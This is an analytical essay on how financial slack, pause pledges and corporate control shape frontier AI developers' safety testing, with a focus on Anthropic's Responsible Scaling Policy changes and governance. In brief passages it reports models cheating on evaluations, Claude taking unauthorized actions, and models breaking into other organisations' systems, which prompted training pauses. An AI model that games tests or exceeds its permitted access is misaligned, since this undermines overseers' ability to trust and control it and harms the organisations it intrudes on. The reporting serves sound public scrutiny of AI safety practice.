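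Developers could therefore fix much of the shortage with sums that are tiny for them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests on testers' need to stay on good terms with developers, who give access voluntarily. Testers could become even more dependent on developers if developers paid them. METR has said it uses free model access and computing credits from developers but doesn't take payment from them for its evaluations. Governments could fund the testing instead, as Britain's does through its AI Security Institute, but developers would still control access unless a law required them to grant it.

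Anthropic's plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company would improve access, but it wouldn't solve every problem. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, so testing just before release is too late. Testing throughout training would take more staff and computing power, but it wouldn't necessarily delay the release.

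### When a safety budget is a useful idea

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is about when it makes sense to talk about a developer's safety budget. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their developers. A safety budget here is how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety, whether that means money, speed or a product it decides not to sell. Someone who wants safer AI can try to enlarge this budget or invent methods that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

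Redwood's argument works best for a developer that cares about the right risks but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. Such a developer will choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. If its progress also has diminishing returns, anything that makes it more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety, so financial slack should help.

Suppose a developer needs $900 million to stay ahead of its rival and spends half of whatever is left on safety. It spends $50 million on safety if its budget is $1 billion, and $550 million if its budget is $2 billion. But if the rival's budget doubles too, and staying ahead takes $1.8 billion, it spends only $100 million of its $2 billion on safety. Redwood similarly argues that technical progress does less for safety than one might expect because it spreads to competitors.

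The idea can also work when the developer doesn't share the concern but people with influence over the developer do. Valuable employees could threaten to quit unless the company adopts the safety measures they think most effective, up to a certain cost. Because they work there, they can also check whether the company does what it agreed to.

Giving a developer more money works badly as a way to improve safety when the developer is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because it will choose whatever pleases them most for the least cost. Suppose two measures each cost $10 million. One cuts the risk of a catastrophe by four percentage points but is hard to explain, while the other cuts it by one point and looks impressive in a public document. A developer that mainly wants to reassure people will choose the second, and it may spend another $10 million on a similar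 measure.

In principle, a law that capped the total risk a developer could impose would push the developer towards the most effective safety measures. Redwood doubts that governments will pass one that works. It expects developers to impose risks so high that a government which believed the estimates would take much more drastic action. If a developer's official assessment put its risk below the cap, Redwood would suspect the assessment.

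How much extra cash helps with safety testing depends on what is scarce. Suppose a test requires 40 specialists for four weeks, and the developer has only 20. The test will take eight weeks, even with another $1 billion in the bank. Over a year, the developer could use the money to hire and train more people. But if every developer did this, they would mostly be bidding for the same few specialists until more people had trained.

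When a developer is short of time for testing, its cash reserves can fund an extra four weeks, but only if managers are willing to delay the release. Otherwise, a larger reserve may pay for a larger training run instead.

Some valuable safety work also needs very little money. Redwood thinks it reasonably likely that a few people using cheap methods inside AI companies will account for an important part of any reduction in the risk from misaligned AI. Their work would hardly show up in a company's accounts, and a developer with modest reserves could afford it almost as easily as Google could.

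## What developers have promised and who controls the money

Financial slack funds a delay only if someone who controls the money wants one. Developers' promises give some idea of what their managers want. But a promise requires nothing of a developer until the situation it covers arises, and the developer usually decides whether that has happened. Charters and share classes are harder to change, but for the most part they only determine who decides whether to delay.

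### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

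That changed on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations:

- It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
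- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race models predict the most danger.

Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a careless rival, needs six months of safety work, and considers any lead of more than a month significant. The old pledge would have required it to pause for six months, but the new one requires only three, after which it can continue with half the work done. Another $100 billion would lengthen the promised delay only if it extended Anthropic's lead. If the rival raised the money instead and cut the gap to two months, the promised delay would shrink to one month.

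The promise also covers only highly capable models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The promise would not cover a model that is very good at hacking but meets neither condition.

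Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July without restoring the old pledge. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic 2026, list of changes), and by July it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to use financial slack to fund a delay but doesn't require it to.

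Anthropic's policy contains few promises about money. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but Anthropic names no amount. It also publishes safety goals with target dates, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal almost three months early. It judged the result itself, but a dated goal at least gives outsiders something to check. A developer can also meet a goal like this without delaying a model.

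### Why a richer company would promise less

Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it weakened the pledge, so it could afford a pause better than ever. The reason it gave was competition, not money. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

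This reasoning would apply no matter how rich Anthropic became, especially since its rivals were also raising money. The pledge had also become more expensive to keep. In 2023, Anthropic had few sales and its models were probably far from the dangerous thresholds, but by early 2026 a pause would have put far more revenue at risk.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. On that view, the old pledge was never as firm as many people thought. But Anthropic can revise the new commitments just as easily, so they aren't strong evidence of what it will do either.

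*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog post, describes a gradual retreat by Anthropic in which every step came at a higher valuation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, responded by lowering the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later lowered it again to 1.7. The link with valuation proves little, because Anthropic's valuation was rising so steadily that almost any series of changes would show the same pattern. The post also overstates the last step by saying the pause commitment was removed outright, since Anthropic kept the two conditional promises. SaferAI's complaint is more serious, because outsiders can check whether a model has passed a numerical threshold but can't easily check whether Anthropic "believes" it has a significant lead.

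Every developer can also use Anthropic's argument about competitors. If each will slow down only when the others do, none will slow down first. Conditional promises can still work if all the developers make them and can see who is keeping them. Anthropic's second promise, to match careful competitors, is conditional in this way, but it requires "strong evidence" about rivals' precautions, and rivals have reasons to keep the details private.

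### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that the resulting incidents or regulation could hurt its business. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning to investors, that Anthropic might discover a model's abilities only after releasing it and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

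These warnings give even a company that cares only about profit a reason to test thoroughly. Anthropic depends heavily on business customers, and it acknowledged that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, as NDTV Profit reported. But by thezvi's reading, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. It also cautioned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures. Investors therefore learned that either hurrying or waiting could lose it money, but not which risk Anthropic would accept if it had to choose.

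Long lists of risks are normal in a prospectus, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of a company's intentions. The lists may still make a delay easier. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had already put off training a model for security reasons, so shareholders who bought afterwards would find it hard to claim that another such delay surprised them.

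### Slowing down alone

Amodei was more willing to talk about slowing down when he wrote for the public. According to Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026), he argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that developers should also consider how fast capabilities grow so that prevention can keep up. If he is right, a larger safety budget can't replace a delay.

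Thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The company would let in outside evaluators, but it wanted the rest of the essay's programme to apply across the industry. About a month later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and its pause in general releases, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

Thezvi's reading was therefore too strong if it meant any delay at all, but it still fits the proposals Amodei made alongside the announcement. According to Vedomosti, he proposed a two-week period during which a new model could not be used to improve other models, apparently as a step for Anthropic itself. He wanted all developers to be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more powerful model to build the next generation. He also thought governments should be able to halt training when safeguards lag behind a model's abilities.

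If the two-week period was meant for Anthropic alone, Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long provided it applied to everyone. Anthropic could have afforded either wait after its listing. Competition, more than money, seems to limit how long it will wait.

### Who can choose to wait

Under the February version of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent of investors, need to approve the risk assessment only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with its rivals. So in most cases Amodei can delay a model without asking shareholders.

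Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product if they think the delay will eventually pay off. But in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against the controlling shareholders of the classified-ads site Craigslist, who had defended a measure against eBay as a way to protect the site's public-service culture. The court held that a for-profit company can't openly reject the aim of increasing its value for shareholders. A public benefit corporation can more safely admit that it is giving up profit for the sake of others.

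The law does much less to require caution. Courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A decision to release a model early or to wait would usually pass that test. Only shareholders, not people harmed by the model, can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. In a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares.

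The Trust has more direct power. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Those directors could replace a chief executive who wanted to rush or delay a release. The trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg, so they wouldn't directly lose money if a delay lowered the share price.

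Anthropic's seven founders control the other board seats. Through a company they own, they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and no right to profits. Many of Anthropic's business partners, including Google and Amazon, hold shares with no vote, so they can't use their stakes to vote for a faster release schedule.

The Trust's power is also limited, because the founders can overrule it with employees' support, as thezvi explains. Employees vote on this through a separate class of shares, and almost all of their votes depend on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. In 2023, Anthropic described a different safeguard that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The newer arrangement protects a cautious founder from the Trust but gives less protection against founders and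 employees who agree that Anthropic should hurry.

Control at the other developers differs mainly in whether anyone must consider more than the interests of the company and its shareholders.

| Developer | Who has control | Duty beyond the company and its shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, and a Trust that elects most directors | Balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people affected |
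| OpenAI | Non-profit foundation that appoints the directors | Put the mission before shareholders' financial interests on safety matters |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with over half of the votes | None of this kind |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | None of this kind |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through special shares in SpaceX | None of this kind |

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says Anthropic's legal status matters more than OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI's written duties look at least as strict. Its business is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, and under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, its directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. A committee of the foundation can stop a release. But the foundation owned about a quarter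 of the business at the time of the agreement, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it loses money if caution makes OpenAI less valuable.

### Can shareholders make a founder hurry?

Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta has let him keep funding an expensive project against investors' wishes. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged the company to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, his plan for shared virtual worlds. The division responsible lost about $16 billion in 2023 and nearly $18 billion in 2024. With the same control, Zuckerberg could probably pay for six more months of testing an AI model despite investors' objections, but he could also release a model that worried everyone else.

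Investors who can't outvote a founder can still sell their shares, which can lower the price. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. If a delay lowers the price by a fifth, an engineer with $10 million in shares loses $2 million on paper and may find a rival's job offer more attractive. Caskey and Ozel's findings on injuries suggest that quarterly targets may add to the pressure.

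Investors may also pay less for the shares at the listing because of the structure. Axios suggested that some might discount Anthropic's shares because of its public purpose. If that lowered the listing price by 5%, Anthropic would have received almost $5 billion less for the same shares. This would be a small price for a company with its reserves, provided that the founders use their freedom.

### Few real tests

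In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. No shareholder could overrule the directors, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many of these employees were soon due to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute wasn't openly about a model's safety, but it shows that the people a company needs can force those who legally control it to back down.

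Nothing comparable has happened at Anthropic. It held back Mythos months before its listing, when the founders' special share did not yet exist, so that decision didn't test the governance structure. The autumn delay didn't test it either, because the chief executive wanted the delay, no conflict with the Trust became public, and the shares rose.

Anthropic's pledge probably had little to do with that delay, which the policy didn't clearly require. Anthropic isn't known to have paused training under the stricter pledge it made in 2023, but it paused twice in 2026, the year it weakened that pledge. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. Its models were more capable in 2026 and had broken into other organisations' systems, which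 may explain the pauses better than any change in its promises.

A harder test could come in January 2027. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. If a rival has released a better model and Anthropic's sales are falling, waiting longer will be expensive, but the founders will have the cash and the votes to keep waiting.
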